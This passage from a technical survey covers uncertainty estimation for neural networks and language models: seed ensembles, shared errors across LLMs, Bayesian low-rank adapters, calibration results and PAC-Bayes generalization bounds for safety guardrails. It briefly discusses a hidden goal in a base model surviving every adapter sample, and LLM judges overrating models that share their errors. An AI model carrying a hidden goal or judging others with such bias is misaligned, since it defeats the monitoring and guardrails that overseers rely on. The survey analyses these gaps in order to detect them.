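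Members that all return 0.5 imply the first situation, and members split between 0 and 1 imply the second. The log loss on pairs of labels can show which is right, but the loss on single labels cannot. Osband and colleagues proved that a predictor with a low loss on single labels can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

They also found a way to get useful disagreement with less computation than separate seeds require. They attached a small network to a trained ImageNet classifier and fed it random numbers, so that the predictions varied from one draw to the next. Together, the two networks achieved a better joint loss than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, with fewer parameters than two such classifiers. But the small network works from the classifier's internal features, so if it receives only the last hidden layer, it cannot respond to anything that layer leaves out.

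### Language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how seeds affect language models. It covers ten complete training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different initial weights and text order in each run. Accuracy was stable across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

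The answers to individual questions were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular answers, 0.5 would mean that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Further training made each model's answers more settled without bringing the seeds closer together. These models are tiny by current standards, and kappa does not correct for accuracy, so the figure may not apply to larger ones.

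Larger models from different companies also share many errors, though they have much less in common than two seeds of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% by chance). A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

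Agreement on errors was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after correction for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure, and both groups warn that more capable models may share more blind spots.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. Certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer count as sharing an error. Questions with wrong answer keys would also make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve.

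Shared errors cause problems when one model checks another. In Kim's study, models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after correction for accuracy. An ensemble whose members differ only in their seed probably has the same weakness, since its members have even more in common.

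### What a change of seed leaves hidden

Networks that differ only in their seed disagree when the training data allow several rules and chance decides which one each network learns, as with the shortcut in BERT and the fifth retinal camera. Errors that come from the data, the architecture or the objective tend to appear in every network, whatever its seed.

If the simulator that generates the training data is wrong, every well-trained network reproduces its mistakes, whatever the seed. Architecture can have the same effect. A network that receives only the total number of heads cannot detect that the coin was swapped halfway through, whatever its weights. The training objective can also cause errors that all the networks share. In the earlier example, a penalty on large weights made every network ignore the flips after the twentieth.

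Developers can expose some of these errors by varying more than the seed. McCoy's group suspected that their networks would have differed even more if BERT's pretraining had also varied. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times, fine-tuned each version 20 times, and found that both stages affected how strongly the networks associated occupations with gender. Using networks with different architectures or from different companies can add more variety, but Abe's and Kim's groups found that many errors persist even then.

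Changing the seed also finds only some of the networks with equal loss. D'Amour's group calls retraining with new seeds "a conservative indicator" of what a training procedure leaves undetermined. If one run in 1,000 learns a particular dangerous rule, an ensemble of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no such network. Its members could then agree as closely as if almost every run had learned the rule, as with the daylight shortcut in the tank photographs, so one could not tell from their agreement alone whether the rule was rare or nearly universal.

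## Averaging over a small part of a large model's weights

Varying more than the seed requires training more networks, which soon takes too much computation when the models are large. Pretraining ten language models separately takes ten times as much computation as pretraining one, and answering each question then takes ten runs. A model with 7 billion weights fills about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so ten of them fill about 140 gigabytes. Researchers who want a weight distribution for a large model therefore usually keep the pretrained weights fixed and vary only a small set of weights that they add afterwards.

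Write W₀ for the pretrained weights, Δ for the added part and T for the data used to train it. The averaged prediction becomes

Q̄(y | x) = ∫ Q_{W₀,Δ}(y | x) p(Δ | T, W₀) dΔ

The integral covers only Δ. The pretrained weights, which are nearly all of the model, remain a point estimate.

### Low-rank adapters

The added part is usually a set of low-rank adapters. Developers use them for fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, so that a layer with input a returns

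h = W₀a + BAa

If W₀ is 4096 × 4096, it has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter has an 8 × 4096 matrix A, which compresses the input to eight numbers, and a 4096 × 8 matrix B, which expands them again. Together they have 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as W₀. Training starts with BA equal to zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's answers at first.

In *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the adapters for the language model Llama-2-7B have 4.48 million trainable weights. Ten sets of adapters that size take up about 90 megabytes. Training one set typically takes 5 to 20 minutes in the experiments in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of these methods. But each set changes the computation inside the model, so an ensemble of ten sets still needs ten passes through all 7 billion weights for every answer.

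### A Gaussian around one solution

The simplest approach is to train several adapters with different seeds and average their answers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) presents Laplace-LoRA, which needs only one trained adapter. It uses the Laplace approximation, which estimates how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their trained values.

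For a single weight w with best value ŵ, the log posterior near its peak is roughly

log p(w | T) ≈ log p(ŵ | T) − ½c(w − ŵ)²

where c is the curvature. This is the logarithm of a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√c, so a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1. For many weights, the covariance matrix of the bell curve is

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F describes how tightly the fine-tuning data constrain each combination of weights, and λ comes from the prior. If the data do not constrain a combination, F contributes nothing and the distribution along it is as wide as the prior. This also happened with the weights attached to the always-black border pixels in MNIST.

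To make a prediction, Yang and colleagues treat the model's output scores as a linear function of the adapter weights, so the scores also follow a bell curve. They then average the probabilities these scores imply. Suppose the trained adapter gives a 0.5% chance of harm, a log-odds of −5.29. If the standard deviation of the log-odds is 2, the average probability is about 2.6%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the average stays at about 0.5%.

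F would have 36 trillion entries for 6 million adapter weights, so Yang and colleagues approximate it one layer at a time by products of smaller matrices. They also tested a less computationally demanding version that covers only the last layer's adapter. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes Laplace-LoRA for its memory use and for needing gradients through the model at test time.

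### Distributions learned during or after fine-tuning

*BLoB* (2024) introduced a variational method, in which developers choose a simple family of distributions and train its parameters directly. Each entry of A gets its own bell curve, while B keeps a single value. Every training step draws a random A, runs the model, and adjusts the means and widths to reduce

average loss + a multiple of KL(distribution of A ‖ prior)

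The Gibbs distribution minimizes an expression of the same form over all possible distributions, but here the search covers only independent bell curves. Since B is the same in every draw and has eight columns, the draws can change a layer's adapter output in at most eight of its 4,096 directions. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation* proposes ScalaBL, which restricts the randomness further, to eight scaling factors between A and B.

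Training-Free Bayesianization, from a 2024 paper of that name, adds random noise to a trained adapter. It searches for the largest noise level that keeps the loss on a reference dataset almost unchanged. Samplawski and colleagues used the fine-tuning data as the reference and allowed a relative change of 0.3%. The method samples part of the equal-loss set around one solution. The loss on questions missing from the reference data does not limit the noise, so the spread of answers to them depends on how the noise happens to affect the model there.

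Lin and colleagues randomize both A and B, generating each from a smaller random matrix. Training takes 1.23 times as long as with an ordinary adapter, and answering with four samples takes 2.8 times as long.

### IVON

IVON is an optimizer that can fit a distribution over every weight in a network, not only the adapters. It keeps a mean m and a width σ for each weight. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) gives the algorithm, which in outline repeats four steps:

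1. Draw a weight setting θ from the bell curves.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at θ.
3. Estimate the curvature as g(θ − m)/σ², and update a running average h of these estimates.
4. Move m against the smoothed gradient, with smaller steps where the curvature is high, and set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

The third step works because the gradient of a quadratic loss with curvature c grows by c for each unit of distance from the centre. Multiplying the gradient by the distance and dividing by σ² therefore gives c on average. In the last step, δ is the penalty on large weights and λ is normally the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, a weight with h + δ = 1 has a width of 0.01, and one with h + δ = 0.01 has a width of 0.1.

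*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) tested IVON on models that answer questions about images, and training took only 0.8% to 4.2% longer than with a standard optimizer. IVON can therefore learn a distribution over all of a network's weights in little more time than one standard training run takes. But the bell curves surround a single solution, and in experiments by Fort and colleagues, samples around one solution differed much less than separately trained networks did.

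### Epinets

The small network that Osband and colleagues attached to an image classifier, called an epinet, avoids a distribution over the main network's weights altogether. Its output is

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ_L(φ(x), z) + σ_P(φ(x), z)

Here μ(x) is the main network's output, φ(x) is some of its internal features, and z is a list of random numbers. σ_P is a network with fixed random weights, and σ_L is a trainable one. Before training, the answers vary with z because of σ_P. During training, σ_L learns to cancel this variation where it would contradict the labels, but much of it can remain where there are no labels.

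Epinets are meant to give good joint predictions about several outcomes, as in the rabbit-and-duck example, but Osband and colleagues trained them with the ordinary loss on single labels. They justified this by proving that, for a simple linear problem, the epinet's predictions approach the exact Bayesian posterior as the number of random inputs grows, provided that training adds suitable noise to the labels.

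The epinet saves computation at test time because the main network runs once per question and only the epinet runs again for each new z. In the ImageNet experiment, σ_P also included small random networks that received the image directly, so the spread could depend on details that the classifier's last layer had dropped. But the term μ(x) was the same in every draw.

### Calibration inside and outside the training distribution

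Most tests of these methods report the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by the model's confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k / n) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

where n_k is the number of answers in bin k and n is the total. If a model gives every answer with 90% confidence and gets 80% right, its ECE is 10%.

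Samplawski's and Lin's groups both fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA, which contains elementary science questions, then tested them on harder exam questions from the MMLU collection. The MMLU columns below show simple averages over five science and mathematics subjects for Qwen3-8B, and over computer science, engineering, law and health for Llama-2-7B. Temperature scaling, included for comparison, does no averaging over weights. It divides all of one adapter's output scores by a constant chosen on separate validation questions.

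| Base model | Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE | MMLU accuracy | MMLU ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | One adapter | 92.4% | 5.6% | 67.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | One adapter, temperature scaling | 92.4% | 3.3% | 67.6% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ten adapters | 92.0% | 5.7% | 68.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Laplace-LoRA | 92.4% | 7.1% | 66.9% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | BLoB | 92.3% | 3.3% | 68.3% | 14.9% |
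| Qwen3-8B | ScalaBL | 91.9% | 2.6% | 68.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Training-Free Bayesianization | 92.3% | 4.1% | 67.7% | 16.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | One adapter | 77.7% | 9.8% | 42.2% | 35.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | One adapter, temperature scaling | 77.7% | 7.2% | 43.3% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 77.6% | 5.4% | 42.5% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Laplace-LoRA, all adapters | 78.1% | 3.5% | 42.7% | 17.2% |
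| Llama-2-7B | BLoB | 81.5% | 3.8% | 42.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6% | 5.7% | 43.1% | 15.2% |

On the unfamiliar questions, several methods cut the calibration error by a third or more, but none raised accuracy by much more than one percentage point. The remaining calibration errors of 11% to 19% are far too large for a guardrail that must distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 5% one.

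Temperature scaling did about as well as the Bayesian methods, which means much of their benefit on this measure comes from lowering confidence in general. But temperature scaling treats two questions alike if the adapter gives them the same scores, even if only one resembles the training data. A weight distribution can give them different confidence levels, as in the Laplace example above, though average calibration error reflects little of this advantage.

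The last-layer version of Laplace-LoRA was well calibrated on OpenBookQA but hardly better calibrated than a single adapter on MMLU. Its log loss on MMLU, however, was slightly better than the full version's. The full version was erratic. When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 42.9%, compared with 7.9% for a single adapter. Averaging over ten adapters trained with different seeds helped Qwen3-8B little, but it reduced the larger Qwen3-14B's ECE on MMLU from 20.8% to 12.8%.

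A model can also have a low ECE without having learned the task. On Winogrande, a set of sentence-completion questions with two options, BLoB gave the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, an ECE of 1.6% when trained on 640 examples. But its accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing, while a single adapter reached 57.4% with an ECE of 40.1%. The BLoB model was well calibrated because it gave each option a probability close to one half, much as an inference network can be calibrated by always returning the prior.

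The largest model in these tests was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Their method reduced its calibration error from 9.0% to 6.3% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.9% compared with 61.8% without it.

More fine-tuning data removed most of the advantage. With 160 Winogrande examples, BLoB cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 26.4% to 12.6%. With 10,234 examples, it cut ECE from 5.3% to 3.5%. Developers of an inference network can simulate as many training cases as they like, so they have less to gain from averaging on the questions those cases cover.

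Samplawski and colleagues found stronger evidence for Bayesian adapters in two other tests. When they added heavy noise to medical scans, single adapters remained confident in their wrong answers, while the Bayesian methods became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The second test used each method to select its own training examples, ten at a time, and all the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended with a lower log loss than single adapters. Part of that gain may come from averaging the answers rather than from better examples.

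### What a shared base model leaves out

Every draw in these methods uses the same W₀, so the average is conditional on one base model. If all the draws put the chance of harm below 1%, their average is below 1% too, however many there are. The variance of the answers shows what is missing:

Var(Q) = E[Var(Q | W₀)] + Var(E[Q | W₀])

The first term is the average variation among adapters on the same base, and the second is the variation between bases. Adapters sampled on a single base give an estimate of the first term but no information about the second.

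Suppose half of the base models that pretraining could produce lead to harm estimates near 0.5%, and the other half to estimates near 5%. Estimates from different adapters on the same base have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so more than 99% of the variance is between bases. If developers have a base of the first kind, their adapters will give estimates near 0.5%, and the guardrail will allow the action. The average over both kinds of base would be about 2.75%.

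An error or a hidden goal in the base model can therefore survive in every sample. An adapter can override such a fault where the fine-tuning data expose it. But if a hidden goal affects answers only in situations missing from those data, fine-tuning provides no signal against it. Random variation in the adapters might disrupt the goal by chance, though the methods don't ensure this.

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same pretrained base. The copies varied widely on some sentence types, but all of them failed on others. Samplawski and colleagues found a similar shared failure when they trained Qwen3-0.6B on logic problems written as formulas and tested it on the same kind of problem drawn as circuits. A single adapter's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 62.5%, and all nine methods compared scored between 60.2% and 63.2% on the circuits. Neither experiment varied the base,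 so the shared errors could come from either the base or the fine-tuning data.

### Use during pretraining

The adapter methods cannot fill this gap because they start from a finished base model. IVON can run during pretraining, and *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) describes using it to train a 125-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A proposed correction to IVON improved the model's predictions but did not speed up training. One can also apply the Laplace approximation to a base model after pretraining. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this at a fixed checkpoint, without adapters.

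Yang and colleagues note that most earlier work on Bayesian language models was about pretraining and that few developers adopted it. They suggest adoption was low because the methods are expensive to scale up and large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated. But good calibration on average does not rule out rare errors shared by every adapter.

IVON and the Laplace approximation also describe the region around a single solution. To see how much the answers depend on the base model, developers need several pretraining runs from different starting weights, as in PolyPythias. They could combine the two approaches by training ten adapters on each of three base models, which would give thirty networks from three pretraining runs. The differences between the three base models' averages would then give a rough estimate of the missing variance term.

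## PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold for weight distributions

Training several base models shows how much their answers vary on the questions they are asked. A generalization bound also covers questions that nobody has asked yet. It guarantees that, with high probability, a predictor's expected loss on new questions exceeds its training loss by at most a certain amount. PAC-Bayes bounds are a family of generalization bounds that apply directly to weight distributions (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Related bounds cover single networks too, so this kind of guarantee is not unique to averaging over weights. All these bounds limit only the average loss on the kind of questions used in training.

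### Statement of the bound

Suppose the training set T consists of n examples drawn independently from one distribution, and the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Write L(w) for the expected loss of the network with weights w on a new example, and L̂(w) for its average loss on T. Before looking at T, developers choose a prior ρ₀ over weights. After training, they choose a weight distribution ρ in any way they like. The computer scientist David McAllester introduced bounds for this situation in the late 1990s. In the form given by Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, the following holds for every ρ at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of T:

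E_{w∼ρ}[L(w)] ≤ E_{w∼ρ}[L̂(w)] + √( (KL(ρ‖ρ₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

The left side is the expected loss, on a new example, of a network drawn at random from ρ. The first term on the right is the average training loss of such networks, which developers can measure. The square root is a penalty that shrinks as n increases and grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖ρ₀), which measures how far training has moved the weight distribution from the prior. The confidence level matters little because δ enters through a logarithm. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million adds only 10.8 to the numerator.

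The bound holds even if the prior doesn't express anyone's beliefs and ρ doesn't come from Bayes' rule. A poor prior only makes the bound looser.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) works through a small example in which the best of 100 classifiers has an error of 26% on 1,000 examples. With a uniform prior over the classifiers, the KL divergence for choosing one of them is ln 100, or about 4.6. A slightly simpler version of the bound then adds 6.2 percentage points to the measured error, so with 95% confidence the true error is below 32.2%.

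### Why the bound holds

The proof begins with a single network chosen before anyone sees the training set. Let g(w) = L(w) − L̂(w) be the gap between its expected loss and its training loss. The training loss is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, and such averages concentrate around their mean, so g(w) is rarely much larger than 1/√n. In exact form,

E_T[exp(2n g(w)²)] ≤ 2√n

This holds for every w, so it also holds on average over the prior. Since the prior does not depend on T, the two averages can trade places. Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

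E_{w∼ρ₀}[exp(2n g(w)²)] ≤ 2√n/δ

This result concerns networks drawn from the prior, before any training. The next step, a change of measure, carries it over to ρ. For any function f of the weights,

E_{w∼ρ}[f(w)] ≤ KL(ρ‖ρ₀) + ln E_{w∼ρ₀}[exp(f(w))]

Setting f(w) = 2n g(w)² gives

2n E_{w∼ρ}[g(w)²] ≤ KL(ρ‖ρ₀) + ln(2√n/δ)

Dividing by 2n and taking the square root finishes the proof, because the mean of g is at most the square root of the mean of g².

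The change of measure adds a penalty that grows as training moves the distribution over networks away from the prior. Suppose that, by chance, one in a million of the networks in the prior perform much better on the training set than on new data. Training could select exactly those networks, but a distribution confined to them has a divergence of at least ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 from the prior, and the penalty includes this divergence. If developers chose the prior after seeing the training set, they could centre it on those networks, which would remove the penalty but leave the gap between performance on the training set and on new data.

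### The first useful bounds for deep networks

For years these bounds were useless for neural networks of realistic size. Alquier describes a network with about a million weights, each +1 or −1, trained on 10,000 images. With a uniform prior over all such networks, the penalty is about 5.9. Researchers call this bound vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 1.

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) obtained the first informative bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy reduced MNIST to two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and trained networks in the ordinary way. They then put a bell curve around each trained weight and adjusted the centres and widths by gradient descent to minimise the bound. The prior consisted of bell curves centred on the random starting weights,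 which worked better than centring them on zero. Wide curves around the trained weights reduce the divergence from the prior, but they raise the training loss unless the loss is flat around their centres.

Their smallest bound came from a network with 471,000 weights and 55,000 training images. Networks drawn from the final distribution had a training error of 2.8%, and the divergence was 5,144. With δ = 0.05, the formula above gives

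0.028 + √((5,144 + 9.1) / 110,000) = 0.028 + 0.216 = 0.244

Dziugaite and Roy lowered this bound to 16.1% with a tighter version of the inequality. Networks drawn from the weight distribution had an error of about 3.4% on test images. The bounds for six architectures ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous, as it should, because nothing can predict random labels.

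A divergence of 5,144 corresponds to about 7,400 bits, or less than a kilobyte, while the weights take up almost two megabytes. The bound is informative because training had to determine so little about the weights.

Later work narrowed the gap between the bound and the test error. Alquier reports a bound of 2.79% on MNIST for networks with a test error of about 2%. The researchers trained the prior on one part of the data and computed the bound on the rest. This is valid because the prior does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound.

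### Random draws, averages and single networks

The bound applies to a predictor that draws new weights from ρ for every question. Developers normally deploy either the average of many draws or one fixed network instead, and both can behave very differently from that predictor.

Suppose 99% of the networks in ρ always give the correct probability, which is 0 or 1 on each question, and the other 1% always give the opposite. The random-draw predictor then has an expected squared error of 0.01 on every question. Averaging the networks' outputs over ρ gives a probability that is off by 0.01, so its squared error is 0.0001. A single network drawn once and used for every question has a 99% chance of being always right and a 1% chance of being always wrong. A bound of 0.01 on the random-draw predictor's expected squared error does not rule out that 1% chance.

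Developers might hope to cover a fixed network by choosing a ρ that puts all its probability on that network. With a continuous prior this fails, because the prior gives any exact weight setting a probability of zero. Take one weight with a standard bell curve as its prior and a trained distribution with the same centre but standard deviation s. The divergence is

KL = ln(1/s) + s²/2 − 1/2

The divergence per weight is 1.8 for s = 0.1, 4.1 for s = 0.01, and 13.3 for s = 0.000001. Each tenfold reduction in s adds about 2.3 per weight, or 2.3 million for a network with a million weights. As s approaches zero, the divergence goes to infinity and the bound becomes vacuous.

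The same problem affects an ordinary deep ensemble. Its weight distribution consists of a few exact settings, and a continuous prior gives them a total probability of zero. The standard bound therefore covers a Bayesian neural network with a bell curve around each weight, but not a few networks trained from different seeds.

### From random draws to the average

When ρ has a finite divergence, the guarantee also holds for the average of the draws' predictions. Squared error and log loss are convex in the prediction, so by Jensen's inequality the average's loss is at most the expected loss of a single random draw.

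Yes-or-no error is not convex, so bounding the error of a weighted majority vote requires a different argument. When the vote is wrong on a question, networks holding at least half of the total probability are also wrong. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice the average error rate of a randomly drawn network. If that average is 3%, the vote's error rate is at most 6%. In practice, votes usually do better than their average member, but this bound alone does not guarantee it.

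Neither argument gives any credit for disagreement between draws. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, derived a bound that does:

log loss of the average ≤ average log loss of the draws − V

V = E_{(x,y)}[ Var_{w∼ρ}(Q_w(y | x)) / (2 max_w Q_w(y | x)²) ]

V is positive whenever the draws give different probabilities. For the two equally weighted coin networks that return 0.79 and 0.89 after three heads, the average loss is 0.448 and V is 0.006, so the bound is 0.442. The actual loss of their average is 0.438.

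Diversity matters under misspecification, which here means that no single weight setting returns the exact target. Suppose these two coin networks are the only candidates. The one at 0.79 has a slightly lower loss, so after a million simulated runs that begin with three heads, the Bayesian posterior puts almost all its probability on it, and the averaged loss is 0.446. An equal mixture would have a lower loss, but the posterior moves further from it as data accumulate. Masegosa shows that, in general, the Bayesian posterior minimizes a bound on the average loss of individual draws and, with enough data, concentrates on the best single network, even if a mixture would predict better. If one candidate is exactly right, this concentration does no harm. Otherwise, minimizing the bound that includes V keeps some diversity, and Masegosa's experiments with Bayesian neural networks illustrate the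 improvement.

Inference networks are almost always misspecified in this sense, because no finite network returns the target posterior for every query. So Masegosa's result is a reason to combine them even when training data are unlimited. But V is an average over the training distribution, so disagreement about a hazard that almost never appears in training adds almost nothing to V. Developers who minimize this bound therefore have little reason to preserve that disagreement.

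### Guarantees for one network

The simplest guarantee for a single network needs no weight distribution. Developers fix the network and then test it on n new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(w) ≤ L̂_test(w) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Test examples cannot be used for training, which is a drawback when data are scarce. PAC-Bayes bounds can be computed from the training examples themselves, so no examples need to be held out.

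Disintegrated bounds apply the PAC-Bayes argument to a single network that developers draw once from ρ. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* traces the idea to two works from 2007. The simplest version replaces the divergence, which is the average of ln(ρ(w)/ρ₀(w)) over all draws from ρ, with the value of that log ratio for the drawn network. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the draw. Viallard and colleagues found that the log ratio varies a lot between draws, which makes it hard to minimize in training. They replaced it with another measure of divergence and applied the result to neural networks. For 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the extra term for covering one network instead of the average was only about 0.002.

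*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) stresses that this bound covers a network that developers draw at random, not one they choose deliberately. A developer who draws 100 networks and keeps the most convenient one needs a bound that holds for all 100 at once. Dividing δ by 100 gives such a bound and adds little to the penalty. A harder problem is that the formula requires the density of ρ at the drawn weights. This density is easy to calculate when ρ is Gaussian, but nobody knows it for the distribution that ordinary training with a random seed produces.

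Compression bounds cover a network chosen in any way at all. They use a discrete prior, which can give an exact weight setting a positive probability. The divergence of a point mass is then ln(1/ρ₀(w)), which is finite. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used a bound of this kind:

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + Δ √( (ln(1/ρ₀(w)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

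Here Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. The proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among all networks in proportion to the prior and applies the single-network argument to each. The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every network at once, including whichever one training produces.

The prior gives higher probability to networks with shorter descriptions. A network that compresses to C bits has a prior probability of roughly 2^−C, so ln(1/ρ₀(w)) is about 0.69C. A network therefore has a good guarantee if it fits the data well and compresses to far fewer bits than there are training examples.

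### Bounds for language models

Log loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi's group first had to bound it. They mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the uniform distribution has a weight of 10%, no token gets a probability below 0.000002, so the loss per token cannot exceed about 18.9 bits.

They applied this to the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. To make the model compressible, they left its random starting weights unchanged and trained only low-rank adapters. They generated the adapters' values from a much shorter list of numbers through a fixed random projection. The table compares the guaranteed loss with the loss on validation text. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 15.62 bits.

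| Trained part of the model | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Validation loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Adapters | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection without adapters | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Adapters with random projection | 12.12 | 10.53 |

The ordinary model predicted text far better than the others but had a vacuous bound. The model with the best bound often produced ungrammatical text. This first result showed that a language model could have a meaningful guarantee, but it did not establish one for a useful model.

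The bound was loose partly because it counted whole documents as examples. Tokens are far more numerous, but each depends on the tokens before it, which violates the independence assumption. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) avoided this assumption by using a result about martingales, sequences in which each new deviation averages to zero given everything before it. They could then count every token, and they obtained informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. They did not change how the models were trained, but stored each weight in two to four bits.

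A rough calculation shows why this works. At two bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 billion bits, while the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root in the bound is about 0.2. If the loss can vary by 18 bits, the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token, well below the 15-bit loss from guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens.

The token-level guarantee is narrower than the document-level one. It bounds the average loss when the training contexts stay the same and only the next tokens are drawn again. Lotfi's group states that it does not cover data with different contexts. A user's question is usually a different context, so the guarantee does not apply to the model's answer.

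### Bounds for GFlowNets

GFlowNets are closer to the inference networks in Scientist AI, since they learn to generate candidates in proportion to a score. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) proposed an early definition of generalization for them and gave a bound for independent data and a bounded loss. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) gave the first non-vacuous numerical bounds.

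A GFlowNet builds each object through a sequence of steps called a trajectory. For each task, Da Silva and colleagues sampled 30,000 independent trajectories. They trained a prior on 60% of them and the weight distribution on all of them, then computed the bound on the 40% not used for the prior. Their loss, which always lies between 0 and 1, was the difference between the network's probabilities and the target's on small batches of finished objects. The bounds were informative on all four tasks, which included generating sets and designing DNA sequences. In ordinary GFlowNet training, however, the trajectories are not independent, because the network's current state influences which ones it samples next.

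They also constructed a failure that such a bound cannot rule out. A network is trained to build sets of a fixed size, where each item adds to the set's score, but training never includes item 1. With 32 items and sets of three, 90.6% of all possible sets lack item 1, so training can cover more than 90% of the finished sets and the network still cannot learn how valuable item 1 is. In their experiment, a GFlowNet trained this way failed to learn the target distribution, while one that sometimes picked items at random during training succeeded.

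Da Silva and colleagues also prove a more general inequality, in which the bound on the network's error grows with the mismatch between the sampling distribution and a uniform one. If sampling leaves out some objects completely, the bound is infinite. For a world model made of theories, the missing object could be the mechanism behind a particular harm. They show that guarantees weaken as trajectories get longer, which would be a disadvantage for complex theories.

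*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) points out that good coverage alone does not justify treating the loss on a sample as the loss on the whole distribution. Developers need a sampling distribution that includes the relevant cases and enough samples from it.

### Bounds for inference networks

With simulation, n can be as large as computation allows, so an inference network can have a much tighter bound than an image classifier. Suppose the divergence from the prior is 100,000, about twenty times the figure for Dziugaite and Roy's small network. The penalty is then 0.22 with a million simulated cases and 0.007 with a billion.

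Simulation also makes new test cases easy to generate. Developers can fix a network and test it on a billion new cases, which measures its expected loss to within 0.00004 with 95% confidence. The same test gives the same margin for the average of five networks, because that average is also a fixed function once training ends. Averaging may lower the loss, but PAC-Bayes theory gives it no special advantage in certifying the expected loss on simulated questions.

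A low bound does not rule out rare failures. Being completely wrong on one query in a billion adds at most 0.000000001 to a network's expected loss, about one seven-millionth of the 0.007 penalty. Alquier describes bounds whose penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the training loss is zero, but with a divergence of 100,000, even these would need about 100 trillion cases to rule out such a failure rate. Testing one fixed network requires fewer cases, since three billion new ones without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that it fails on less than one in a billion.

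These counts assume that someone can recognize each failure, which is difficult when the simulator returns an outcome instead of a posterior probability. Even a network that returns the target probability of 0.841 after three heads has an expected squared loss of 0.134, because the next flip is random. A bound on the loss therefore limits the distance from the target posterior only if developers know how much of the loss is unavoidable.

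### What a bound on harm would need

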